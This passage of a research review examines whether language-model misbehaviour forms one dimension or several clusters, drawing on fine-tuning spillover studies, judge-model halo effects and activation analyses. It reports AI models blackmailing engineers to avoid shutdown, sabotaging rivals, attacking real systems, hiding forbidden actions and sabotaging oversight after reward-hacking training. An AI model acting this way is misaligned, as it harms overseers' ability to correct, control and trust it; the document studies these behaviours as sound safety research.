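Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B changed by nearly the same amount overall, but sycophancy increased noticeably only in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-4-31B, deception accounted for about 70 per cent of the total change. A single factor with the same loadings in every model would not produce these differences. The increase in deception looks larger than it was, because the models were already deceptive in 46 to 70 per cent of test cases before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B's .43 therefore corresponds to a rise of 13 to 23 percentage points, which is still far more than its other behaviours changed.

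The single rate's success is also weaker evidence for a general factor than it seems, because fine-tuning changed some models much more than others. It hardly affected Qwen3.8-27B, possibly because the method altered only part of that model's unusual architecture. When such different models are pooled, all eight behaviours will tend to rise together, even if only the models' responsiveness to training links them. Comparing the effects of different data sets within one model would be more informative.

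Some of the unexplained variance must arise because eight questions are a rough measure, but a version with 56 questions still left 35.8 per cent unexplained. A broad tendency towards bad behaviour, with several partly separate kinds beneath it, fits these results better than either a single dimension or entirely separate kinds.

### Does good behaviour spread as easily?

If good and bad behaviour are two ends of one dimension, training a model in one good habit should improve its behaviour in general. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They fine-tuned a model that insecure code had made misaligned on correct health advice. After only 35 training steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.5 per cent, although health advice has little to do with code.

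Quick recovery may be due to a superficial feature of the training examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They did not test Wang and colleagues' models, but their result shows that such a feature can make a model appear to change character.

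Anthropic's attempts to improve its Claude models are a more practical test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to change how Claude behaved in fictional dilemmas, where it sometimes sabotaged a rival's work or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

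But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked just as well on the tests and also improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

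The Persona Selection Model offers a plausible reason for the difference. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of the test cases, so another example of an assistant declining to blackmail someone is weak evidence about that assistant's character. Many characters would decline, some only because they expect to be caught. Fewer would explain why blackmail is wrong, and those characters would probably behave well in other situations too.

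The narrow result does not prove that blackmail and other misbehaviour lie on separate dimensions, because the model may have learned how to respond to one type of test without moving along any broader factor. The broader results show that some training can improve several behaviours at once, but not that it improves all of them equally, as a single factor with equal loadings would require.

Which behaviours spread also depends on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents describing a different set of intended values, and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. The links between behaviours therefore depend at least partly on earlier training, so a factor structure found in one model may not hold in another.

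Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) was less optimistic about Anthropic's progress. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found both narrow and broad effects and warned that their tests covered a limited range of situations. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Good results on blackmail tests evidently did not rule out these other kinds of misbehaviour.

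The number of dimensions affects how much developers can rely on training and testing only some behaviours. Suppose that a model is two units too high on both harmful advice and deception, and its developers use training to correct the harmful advice completely. With the loadings used earlier, deception would still be about 1.0 units too high if there is one factor, 1.5 if there are two correlated factors, and 2 if the factors are independent.

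A test of harmful advice would give the same perfect result in all three cases. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a model whose training rewarded cheating on coding tasks. It scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight.

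## What clusters appear when many traits are induced in language models?

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model on something bad and look for other bad behaviour. To find out how many dimensions a model's behaviour has, researchers need to induce good, bad and neutral traits one at a time and measure all the others after each change. Hunter and colleagues did this with 24 traits in three models. Their factor analysis of 19 of the traits gave three clusters, which were much the same in every model. The clusters only partly resemble stability and plasticity, and a general factor could still lie above them.

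### Inducing the traits

The first model was Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small assistant. The second was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the same model before its training as an assistant. The third was Nemotron-3-Super-120B, which is more than ten times larger and comes from a different family.

Some of the 24 traits, such as agreeableness, neuroticism and narcissism, come from personality psychology. Others, such as power-seeking, self-preservation and sycophancy, are common concerns in AI safety. The rest include care for animals, claims to be sentient or superintelligent, and three kinds of moral reasoning, based on rules (deontological ethics), consequences (utilitarian ethics) and character (virtue ethics).

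For each trait, the researchers prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, each with one answer that showed a lot of the trait and one that showed little. Because an answer can reveal several traits at once, like a blended item in a questionnaire, they also scored every answer on the other traits. They rewrote or replaced questions whose answers differed clearly on more than one unintended trait. DeYoung's objection to the Mini-Markers applies here too, because removing the overlap between traits may also remove something they really share.

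They induced each trait in up to four ways:

- A system prompt told the model to show the trait.
- In-context learning placed eight example answers before the question.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 example answers.
- Reinforcement learning (a method called GRPO) let the model write its own answers and rewarded those that showed more of the trait.

The first two methods change only the model's input text, while the other two change the model itself. Hunter and colleagues did not use every method on every model. They used ten combinations of model and method, for 240 runs, and excluded 24 in which the target trait barely rose or even fell. They also used fine-tuning to lower seven of the traits in each model, which added 21 runs for a total of 237.

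### Measuring spillover

Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged the answers. It first decided whether an answer gave any evidence about the trait, and then scored the trait from 0 to 100. Spillover is the change in trait B after researchers induce trait A. To calculate it, they converted each score s as follows:

x = ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), where q = (s + 0.5) ÷ 101

S(A→B) = (average x for B after inducing A − average x for B before) ÷ σ

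Here σ is the standard deviation of x for trait B, across answers from the original model and all the versions altered by the same method.

The conversion gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 65 adds .61 to x, while a rise from 80 to 95 adds 1.49. This suits a trait like compliance with harmful requests, where going from almost never complying to sometimes complying matters more than a similar change in the middle of the scale. If σ is 2 and every score for a trait rises from 50 to 80, spillover is 1.37 ÷ 2, or about .68.

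In a typical run, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target trait (median ratio .27). Runs that changed the target more also tended to change the other traits more.

### Treating altered models as people

Factor analysis needs far more than three subjects, so Hunter and colleagues counted each altered version of the three models as one subject and used its changes on the 19 traits in place of a person's questionnaire scores. They analysed each model separately, with 89 subjects for Qwen3.5-9B, 75 for its base version and 73 for Nemotron.

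Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, gave each of 33 models 21 prompts and treated the 693 model-prompt combinations as subjects. They found five factors of values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. But their data mix lasting differences between models with the effects of prompts, so a factor could come from either.

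In the analysis by Hunter and colleagues, every subject is the same model after a different intervention. A correlation between agreeableness and care for the user would therefore mean that interventions that raise one tend to raise the other. In studies of people, such a correlation comes from differences that already exist between individuals.

The researchers also choose this population, because they decide which traits to induce. A battery with several traits related to ambition tends to produce an ambition factor, just as a language with many words for extraversion tends to produce an extraversion factor.

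Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each method's average spillover so that traits would not correlate because of, for example, a change common to all the fine-tuned versions. They also left out five traits they did not regard as personality: certainty, weighing outcomes by their probability, strict adherence to procedure, care for aesthetics, and compliance with harmful requests.

### The three clusters

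The table gives each trait's main loading, averaged over the three models. The names of the clusters are shorthand.

| Cluster | Traits and loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism .86, claiming superintelligence .85, risk affinity .83, power-seeking .81, sycophancy .73, claiming sentience .54, resource acquisition .51 |
| Care | Agreeableness .88, care for the user .83, punitiveness -.68, care for animals .59, virtue ethics .50, spitefulness -.44, neuroticism -.43 |
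| Honesty and rules | Honesty-humility .92, cooperation .78, deontological ethics .75 |
| No clear cluster | Utilitarian ethics -.29, self-preservation -.07 |

The three factors account for about half of the variance in the 19 traits. Most of that comes from the loadings in the table, whose squares add up to 47 per cent of the total variance.

Hunter and colleagues used Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two lists of loadings, to check whether the models had the same factors. Psychologists usually treat a value of .85 or more as a sign that two factors are the same. Every factor in every model reached at least .92 when compared with the other two models. When the researchers shuffled the scores for each trait, the coefficient exceeded .58 only 5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the clusters are not chance results, but weaker evidence that they would appear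 in language models generally, because two of the three models are versions of the same one and all three answered the same questions.

The clusters separate two kinds of bad behaviour that a single dimension would combine. Grandiose traits such as narcissism and power-seeking belong mainly to one factor, and hostile traits such as punitiveness and spitefulness belong to another. Sycophancy rose and fell with narcissism and claims of superintelligence, which is surprising because telling users what they want to hear might seem like excessive agreeableness. The three may go together because they can all involve claims that go beyond the evidence.

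Self-preservation did not fit any cluster, so a developer who tested one trait from each cluster would learn almost nothing about it. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience still raised self-preservation by 1.10, and harmless training raised it more often than any other worrying trait.

### Results that one dimension does not predict

The table shows some of the clearest cases in which training the models to have a good trait made them worse in another way. The figures are averages over the three models after fine-tuning.

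| Trait trained | Trait that changed | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +.62 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | -.52 |
| Cooperation | Care for the user | -.52 |
| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | +.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +.56 |

A cooperative assistant's tendency to go along with whatever the user wants might explain why it complies with harmful requests, but not why it also became less agreeable and cared less about the user. Some of these changes also followed fine-tuning on other traits, so the examples of cooperation did not cause all of them. Still, fine-tuning on a desirable trait made the models worse in several respects.

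The three clusters do not predict this result either. Cooperation and agreeableness load mainly on separate, uncorrelated factors, so training one should hardly affect the other. Certainty is neither good nor bad in itself, yet training models to state their views confidently had an even larger effect, lowering agreeableness by 2.2.

Spillover often went mostly one way, which is another problem for any account based on common factors, because a common factor should link two traits equally in both directions. Training in honesty-humility lowered narcissism by .59, while training in narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only .08. Similarly, spitefulness training raised power-seeking by .43, while power-seeking training raised spitefulness by .12.

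Asymmetric effects between traits were widespread. Across pairs of traits, Hunter and colleagues used the effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was .56 for reinforcement learning but only .18 for fine-tuning. Some asymmetry is expected, because one training run may change its target trait more than another does. One-way effects look more like one trait influencing another, as calmness might influence kindness in people, than like two traits with a common cause.

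The method of inducing a trait also mattered. Fine-tuning the other two models on the same traits best predicted the side effects of fine-tuning in one model (rank correlation .71). The correlation was .58 for system prompts in the same model and .42 for reinforcement learning. If there were a single dimension, the method should not matter. Random error would also lower these correlations, but it cannot alone account for a figure as low as .42, since fine-tuning across models reached .71.

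### Do the traits go together as they do in people?

Hunter and colleagues also tested whether correlations between human traits predict how inducing one trait in a model changes its other traits. In people, for example, honesty-humility correlates about -.40 with narcissism, so inducing narcissism in a model should lower its honesty-humility.

They matched the models' traits to the nearest human ones and gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of known human correlations, but not their results. Claude gave each trait loadings on six human factors, such as agreeableness and rule-following, and calculated each forecast with this formula:

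Forecast(A→B) = 0.8 × cos(A, B) × r_A × r_B

The cosine measures how similar the two traits' loadings are. Each r is a weight that is lower for traits without a clear human counterpart, such as claiming sentience. If two traits both have weights of 1 and their loadings are 60 degrees apart, the forecast is .40.

The rank correlation between forecast and observed spillover was .32 across 1,909 fine-tuning results, and .41 for the 58 results involving the pairs with the strongest human correlations. The three models' patterns of spillover correlated .69 with each other, so Hunter and colleagues conclude that human psychology accounts for roughly half of what is predictable. Measured by shared variance, the proportion is about a fifth, because .32 squared is about 10 per cent and .69 squared is about 48 per cent.

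The .32 isn't clearly due to human psychology either. Claude's forecasts were about as accurate (.34 to .35) when it could use any approach, so applying human correlations systematically gave no visible advantage. Those correlations may still matter, because Claude's intuitions probably include a good deal of knowledge about people.

The forecast worked best for traits with close human counterparts. The rank correlation was between .49 and .71 for spillover onto narcissism and power-seeking, but -.14 for self-preservation. It was -.44 for the side effects of cooperation training, so the human pattern tended to rank those effects in the wrong order. The formula also predicts the same spillover from one trait to another as in the reverse direction, so it could not predict the one-way effects.

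### Which resemblances to stability and plasticity are real?

The 24 traits include agreeableness and neuroticism, but there is no scale for extraversion or openness, the two traits that make up plasticity, or for conscientiousness, one of the three that make up stability. These experiments therefore cannot test whether either metatrait exists in language models.

Agreeableness and emotional stability went together in the care cluster, as they do in the stability metatrait. Their loadings (.88 and, with neuroticism reversed, .43) imply a correlation of .38, within the range that multi-informant studies have found in people. But neuroticism had its largest loading on this factor in only two of the three models. Five of the ten attempts to raise neuroticism also failed, so the factor depends heavily on how neuroticism changed when researchers were inducing other traits.

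Because the honesty cluster includes following rules, it slightly resembles conscientiousness, or Digman's idea of socialisation, though mostly in name. Deontological ethics is a way of reasoning about right and wrong, and a model can reason this way but still leave a task half finished. Strict adherence to procedure would have been a closer match for conscientiousness, but it was one of the five traits left out. In people, agreeableness and conscientiousness share a metatrait, whereas here agreeableness and the rule-following traits load mainly on different factors.

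Grandiosity is a poor match for plasticity, although it includes boldness and a taste for risk. Plasticity means exploration, and none of the traits in this cluster involves curiosity or interest in new things. Narcissism and claims of superintelligence are closer to egoistic self-enhancement.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested the metatraits more directly by changing all of the Big Five in 13 models. They used steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes:

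h → h + αv

h is the activation at one layer, and α is how strongly it is pushed along the direction v. Like the misalignment direction in the previous section, v is a difference between average activations, here for 500 statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite. The researchers raised α in steps, scored the model's answers on all five traits at each step, and correlated the target trait's score with each of the others.

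Each pair of traits has four such correlations, because researchers can raise or lower either trait. Blas and colleagues counted a pair as matching the two-factor model only if all the available correlations had the predicted sign.

| Pair of traits | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 10 |
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | 4 |
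| Emotional stability and conscientiousness | 1 |

No model matched on all four pairs, and only 24 of the 52 cases (46 per cent) matched. Blas and colleagues conclude that the models depart from the two-factor pattern. Their conclusion is right for plasticity, which appeared in fewer than a third of the models, and for the link between emotional stability and conscientiousness.

The 46 per cent is harder to interpret. A pair would match by chance about 6 per cent of the time if its four signs were independent. But steering effects were often close to linear, so raising and lowering the same trait would usually give the same sign, and chance matches would be more common. The comparison also covers only the four pairs within the metatraits. Without the other six pairs, we can't tell whether agreeableness and conscientiousness are specially linked or whether most desirable traits rise together.

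These correlations also measure how consistently two scores change together, not how much they change. If each step of steering raises conscientiousness by a large fixed amount and agreeableness by a tiny fixed amount, the two correlate perfectly.

### Could a general factor lie above the three clusters?

Hunter and colleagues used varimax, an orthogonal rotation, which keeps their three clusters uncorrelated. Their analysis therefore does not show whether a general factor connects the clusters.

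Suppose the three clusters, scored so that the desirable end is high, correlate .4 with each other, and each trait loads .8 on its own cluster. A general factor could then explain 40 per cent of the variance in each cluster. Varimax would give each trait a loading of about .77 on its own factor and .15 on each of the other two. Those small secondary loadings would be the only sign of the general factor, and most researchers would ignore them. With an oblique rotation, a researcher could look for a factor above the three, as Musek did above stability and plasticity.

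*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found evidence for a general factor by comparing finished models. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Its 904 scenarios put the models under pressure, for example by having a user with impressive credentials insist on a mistake. The correlations between behaviours averaged .54, and over 95 per cent of them were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 7.8 per cent for the second.

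This result and the three clusters can both be correct, because the two studies address different questions. A developer that puts more work into safety will probably improve many behaviours separately, and its models will then score higher on all of them. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across developers could produce the factor. The factor also correlated .72 with a measure of general capability, so the two share about half their variance.

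Petrova and Burden suggest that if behaviours have so much in common, training on one may transfer to others. The cooperation result is a reason not to rely on this. Two behaviours can be correlated across finished models even if training on one doesn't change the other. Similarly, students at good schools tend to do well in both music and mathematics, but teaching a student more music may not improve their mathematics.

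Self-preservation was the exception in this study too, and it has little to do with general good behaviour in either study. Its loading here was -.11, the only negative one, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variance. Petrova and Burden take this as a sign that well-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their scale gives the highest score to ideal behaviour, so a negative loading should mean the reverse, and this one is too small to support either reading.

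### Other ways of dividing up model behaviour

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to rate themselves on statements about how assistants behave. An oblique rotation gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Responsiveness was a broad "good assistant" factor that drew on 11 of the 12 groups of statements. Guardedness, the tendency to refuse doubtful requests, was almost unrelated to the other four, with correlations no larger than .09.

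These factors come from what models write about themselves, though, which is a poor guide to what they do. When 151 people rated the models' answers to ordinary requests, their ratings correlated only .09 on average with the models' self-ratings. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), models' answers to human questionnaires also don't fall into the same groups as people's answers. Scoring what a model writes in response to a situation, as Hunter and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

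Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, measured which actions models took and what kinds of words they used in 27,803 records of 80 models working on tasks such as programming and research. They found two factors in the actions, planful and deliberate, and four in the language: talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. For most of these factors, neither end is obviously good or bad, so much of the variation between models may have nothing to do with alignment. The factors again matched human traits poorly. For example, models that described themselves as extraverted were hardly more energetic in their language (r = .07).

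Zhao and colleagues also used varimax and analysed actions and language separately, so their study does not settle whether there is a general factor either.

Studies of models' activations find a main axis that looks something like good versus bad, as well as other axes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the activation directions for about 240 traits in each of three models. The first principal component ran from traits that people expect of an assistant to traits that its developers would discourage. It took four components to explain 70 per cent of the variance in two of the models, and seven in the third.

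In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, act out both ends of 385 traits, such as joyful and miserable. The difference in its activations between the two ends gave a direction for each trait. The two main axes among these directions were two ways of being good, social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another. The relations among the directions correlated .77 with those among traits in millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters.

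A model that is warm but incompetent, or competent but cold, would have no clear place on a single scale from bad to good. However, Geng and colleagues measured how a model represents characters, including villains it would not normally imitate. The close match with human ratings suggests that the model has learned which traits people believe go together, but that doesn't mean its own traits will change together in training.

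Results from harmful fine-tuning also suggest that honesty is partly separate from other good behaviour. Domingues and colleagues used a model's overall misalignment rate to predict changes in eight behaviours. The rate explained 79 per cent of the variance in hostility towards humans but only 28 per cent of the variance in deception. This fits the separate honesty cluster, although the two studies measured different things. Honesty-humility also covers boastfulness, and a model can be deceptive without being boastful.

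## Are the clusters in the models or in the measurement?

One language model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave all the scores behind the three clusters of traits. In studies of people, the halo effect inflates the correlations between traits when all the ratings come from one rater, so the clusters in language models also need to be checked with other raters.

Hunter and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this problem by writing separate test questions for each trait. A model's scores for agreeableness and honesty come from different answers, so the judge's opinion of a single answer can't affect both. But a style that runs through all of a model's answers could still affect both scores. If training makes a model curt, for example, the judge may lower its scores for both traits, even though a curt answer can be honest.

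### Informants for a language model

A second informant helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Another judge model is the cheapest choice, and human raters are the obvious alternative. In Contreras's study of 25 models, ratings by people and by a panel of three judge models correlated .51 on average. The human ratings were fairly noisy, with reliability between .31 and .62 from about 37 ratings per model. People have halo effects too.

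A model's description of itself is a poor guide to its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits rarely predicted what models did in tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found better agreement between self-reports and behaviour with a more detailed questionnaire. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link for honesty remained but the link for sycophancy disappeared. Using a single conversation is like relying on a single rater, because a model can match its behaviour to what it has just written about itself.

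Recorded actions, such as whether a model reports a failed test or finishes a dull task, don't depend on anyone's impression. But one action can reflect several traits, like a blended item. Hunter and colleagues scored only written answers of at most 512 tokens (roughly 400 words), so their clusters may not extend to what models do in longer tasks.

Another check is to induce the trait by a different method. This changes the model but not the rater, so it can show that a cluster depends on the method but can't remove the judge's bias. Reinforcement learning may have increased the effect of that bias, because GPT-5.6-luna's scores also served as the reward. If the judge gives confident answers higher scores whatever the trait, this training will teach a model to write them, and the judge will then score that model higher on other traits too. That might be one reason why spillover was more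 symmetrical after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

### Two judges can share a halo

As a check on GPT-5.6-luna's scores, Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 answers, 50 for each trait, using the same instructions. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of .92 overall and between .69 and .95 for individual traits. This is good evidence that little in the scores is peculiar to GPT-5.6-luna, but it does not rule out a halo effect that both judges share.

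In the halo equation used for human raters, a is the loading on the trait and b the loading on halo. If both judges have exactly the same halo, their agreement is a² + b², and two unrelated traits will correlate b² even when a different judge scores each one. Very different combinations give the same agreement:

| Loading on the trait | Loading on shared halo | Agreement between judges | Correlation between unrelated traits |
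|---|---|---|---|
| .96 | 0 | .92 | 0 |
| .90 | .33 | .92 | .11 |
| .80 | .53 | .92 | .28 |

Judges are likely to share mistakes. *JABER* (2026) points out that they often have training data, prompts and scoring criteria in common, so several judges may supply less independent evidence than their number suggests. If five judges' errors all correlate .5 with one another, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

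*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6-luna among the judges. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. For one set of assistant replies, average agreement was .66 between judges and .31 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge, Jev, was a classifier that returns probabilities without an explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error 96 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent if their errors were independent. The human ratings also contain mistakes, so the judges may have been right in some of these cases.

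The most direct evidence of halo comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored essays on five skills. After adjusting for essay quality and each judge's strictness, a judge's five scores still correlated .26 on average. A further comparison found no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human markers. Scoring each skill in a separate request roughly halved the halo in six cheaper models, from .31 to .16. Hunter and colleagues scored traits separately, which should help, but some halo could remain.

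Model judges can also agree with each other and still differ from human raters. In Contreras's study, models' self-ratings of responsiveness correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference between these correlations was only just significant (p = .04) in a sample of 25 models, so it may not be reliable. If it is real, checking whether the three judges agreed would not have revealed it, even though they came from different developers.

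Hunter and colleagues compared their judge with human raters only in spot checks, which can catch obvious mistakes but can't show whether the clusters would appear in human ratings. Testing that would require people to rate many altered versions of a model on many traits.

### Traits that change whatever the target

Fine-tuning changed some traits in much the same way whichever trait the researchers were trying to induce. Hunter and colleagues call this *drift*, which they measured as the average change in a trait across fine-tuning runs aimed at other traits. Drift predicted spillover at .58, even though the prediction didn't take into account which trait was being induced.

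They also trained three copies of each model on data meant to show no particular trait. The resulting changes predicted spillover at .34. The table compares the two kinds of change in Qwen3.5-9B.

| Trait | Average drift | After neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +.72 | +.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +.56 | +.15 |
| Care for the user | -.99 | -.34 |

During fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its base version, the model before its training as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a rank correlation of .88 with the original difference between the two versions, and .72 after adjusting for each trait's starting level. Fine-tuning may therefore have undone some of the assistant training, which could explain part of the surprising loss of care for the user after cooperation training.

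The training examples can cause drift too. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on neutral answers written by other models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, Llama's traits moved towards Qwen's (r = .90). The correlation was .71 with GPT-4.1-mini's answers and .38 with Nemotron's, which was no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the answers in the main experiment, so some of what the runs share may be Claude's style.

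Not all fine-tuning causes much drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that, in a test with school mathematics problems, changes in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were mostly within the margin of error. Character probably shows less in mathematics answers than in the open-ended answers that Hunter and colleagues used.

Drift can produce clusters if some runs drift further than others. A run that drifts twice as far will show twice the rise in claims of sentience and twice the drop in care for the user, so these two traits will correlate negatively. If every run drifts by the same amount, the correlations between traits don't change, and Hunter and colleagues had already subtracted each method's average.

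Drift would produce a single factor running from assistant to base model, with care for the user at one end and claims of sentience at the other. But these two traits loaded mainly on separate, uncorrelated factors. Drift may affect some of the loadings, but it is unlikely to explain all three clusters.

### Three factors, or one or two?

Hunter and colleagues used *parallel analysis* to decide how many factors to keep. This method retains a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The result was three factors for both Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but Hunter and colleagues used three for every model. Nemotron may therefore have a further cluster that the three-factor solution leaves out.

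When only the fine-tuning runs that raised a trait were included, parallel analysis suggested one or two factors. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning moves a model along only one or two dimensions and that the third cluster comes from mixing methods, because the analysis had only 14 to 18 runs per model for 19 traits. With so few runs, parallel analysis can miss weaker factors. By a standard approximation, the first factor must explain over 20 per cent of the variance to exceed the random benchmark with 16 runs, compared with about 12 per cent with 89.

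Repeatedly drawing 16 runs at random from the full set would help separate these explanations. If those samples also gave one or two factors, the small number of runs would be enough to explain the result. If they usually gave three, the structure would probably depend on the method.

### What activations add

Activations are the source of data least like a judge's ratings, because no one has to rate an answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits, one at a time. They averaged each fine-tuned model's activations over 50 neutral prompts and subtracted the original model's average to get one direction per trait.

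All 276 pairs of the 24 directions had positive cosines, from .09 to .84. Even the directions for traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed partly the same way. Much of this similarity came from a component that all the fine-tuned models shared, which made up about 52 per cent of each direction's length. By itself, this component gives any two directions a cosine of .52², or .27. A pair's total cosine would be negative only if the remaining parts had a cosine below about -.37, so the positive cosines don't show that all the traits belong to one dimension.

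After the researchers removed the shared component, supposedly opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = .68). Of the six behavioural factors in the earlier data, only empathy reappeared more clearly than expected by chance. This counts against the behavioural factors corresponding to simple directions in a model's activations.

It tests the three later clusters less directly, because the model, the traits and the factors were all different. The prompts were also neutral, so they would miss the difference between a model trained to be spiteful and a kind one if that difference appears mainly when someone insults the model.

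Geng and colleagues' 385 trait directions had almost nothing in common, with an average cosine of .003 over all 73,920 pairs. They computed each direction as the difference between opposite ends of a trait, which cancels anything the two ends share. Hunter and colleagues instead subtracted the original model's activations, so the general effects of fine-tuning remained.

The relations among Geng and colleagues' directions also resembled human ratings, and a single good-to-bad axis explains only part of the resemblance. The correlation was still .61 without the largest component.

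But activations may still reflect human bias. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "calm" and "dependable" had a cosine of .75, and those for "outgoing" and "careless" .64. The paper attributes such links to stereotypes in the training text. The link between "calm" and "dependable" looks like stability, but it may only reflect writers' belief that calm people are reliable. Other pairs don't fit the two metatraits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) gives agreeableness and openness as an example of correlated directions, although they belong to different metatraits.

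### What questionnaires measure in a model

Early questionnaire studies had a more basic problem. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". They measured this by reversing the scores for the opposite statements and comparing their average with that of the other statements. On a five-point scale, the difference was close to zero in people, but 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

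They also asked the models to answer as 100 different characters. None of the models reproduced the clear grouping of items into five traits that human answers show. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to check that the lower-level traits exist before looking for stability and plasticity above them.

Newer methods imitate human answers better. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained two small models on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people. They defined each simulated person by five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, rather than by a written description. On questions left out of training, the factors in the models' answers had an average congruence of .85 to .87 with human factors. By comparison, written descriptions gave at most .50 with one of these models, and two halves of the human sample reached .99 with each other.

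Milano and Marocco then tested for a general evaluative halo. The simulated people completed questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. For one trained model, the correlations between these questionnaire scores and the Big Five matched published human patterns at .87 on average. But an invented profile that treated all desirable traits alike matched them at .82, so this comparison could hardly distinguish knowledge of the traits from a halo effect.

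A regression with all five traits was a better test, because it shows what each trait predicts beyond the other four. In all ten trained models, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership. A uniform halo would not produce this pattern. But the expected trait was the strongest predictor of procrastination in only six models, and of self-esteem in only five. Some halo also remained. Openness correlated .37 with grit in the simulated people but .08 in real people who answered the same items.

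Milano and Marocco's method can't show whether stability and plasticity exist in language models, because they gave their simulated people the same correlations among the Big Five as the human sample. Any metatraits in the human answers, including those due to halo, would therefore carry over to the simulated people.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, compared 50 models, rather than simulated people, using 45 questionnaires on topics such as personality, emotion and values. The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores, and the second 12.0 per cent.

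The large component resembles a general factor of personality but differs in content. Models at one end more readily claimed feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other gave more socially desirable answers. The component therefore at least partly reflects differences in how models describe themselves. Ratings of the items' content explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how strongly the items related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear.

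### Three different populations

Sühr and colleagues asked whether a language model is one individual or a population. Researchers have since built populations in at least three ways, and a factor means something different in each.

| Population | What varies | What a factor may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | The character a model imitates | Beliefs about people, or correlations that researchers supplied |
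| Different models | Developer, training and capability | Behaviours that developers improve together, or habits of answering |
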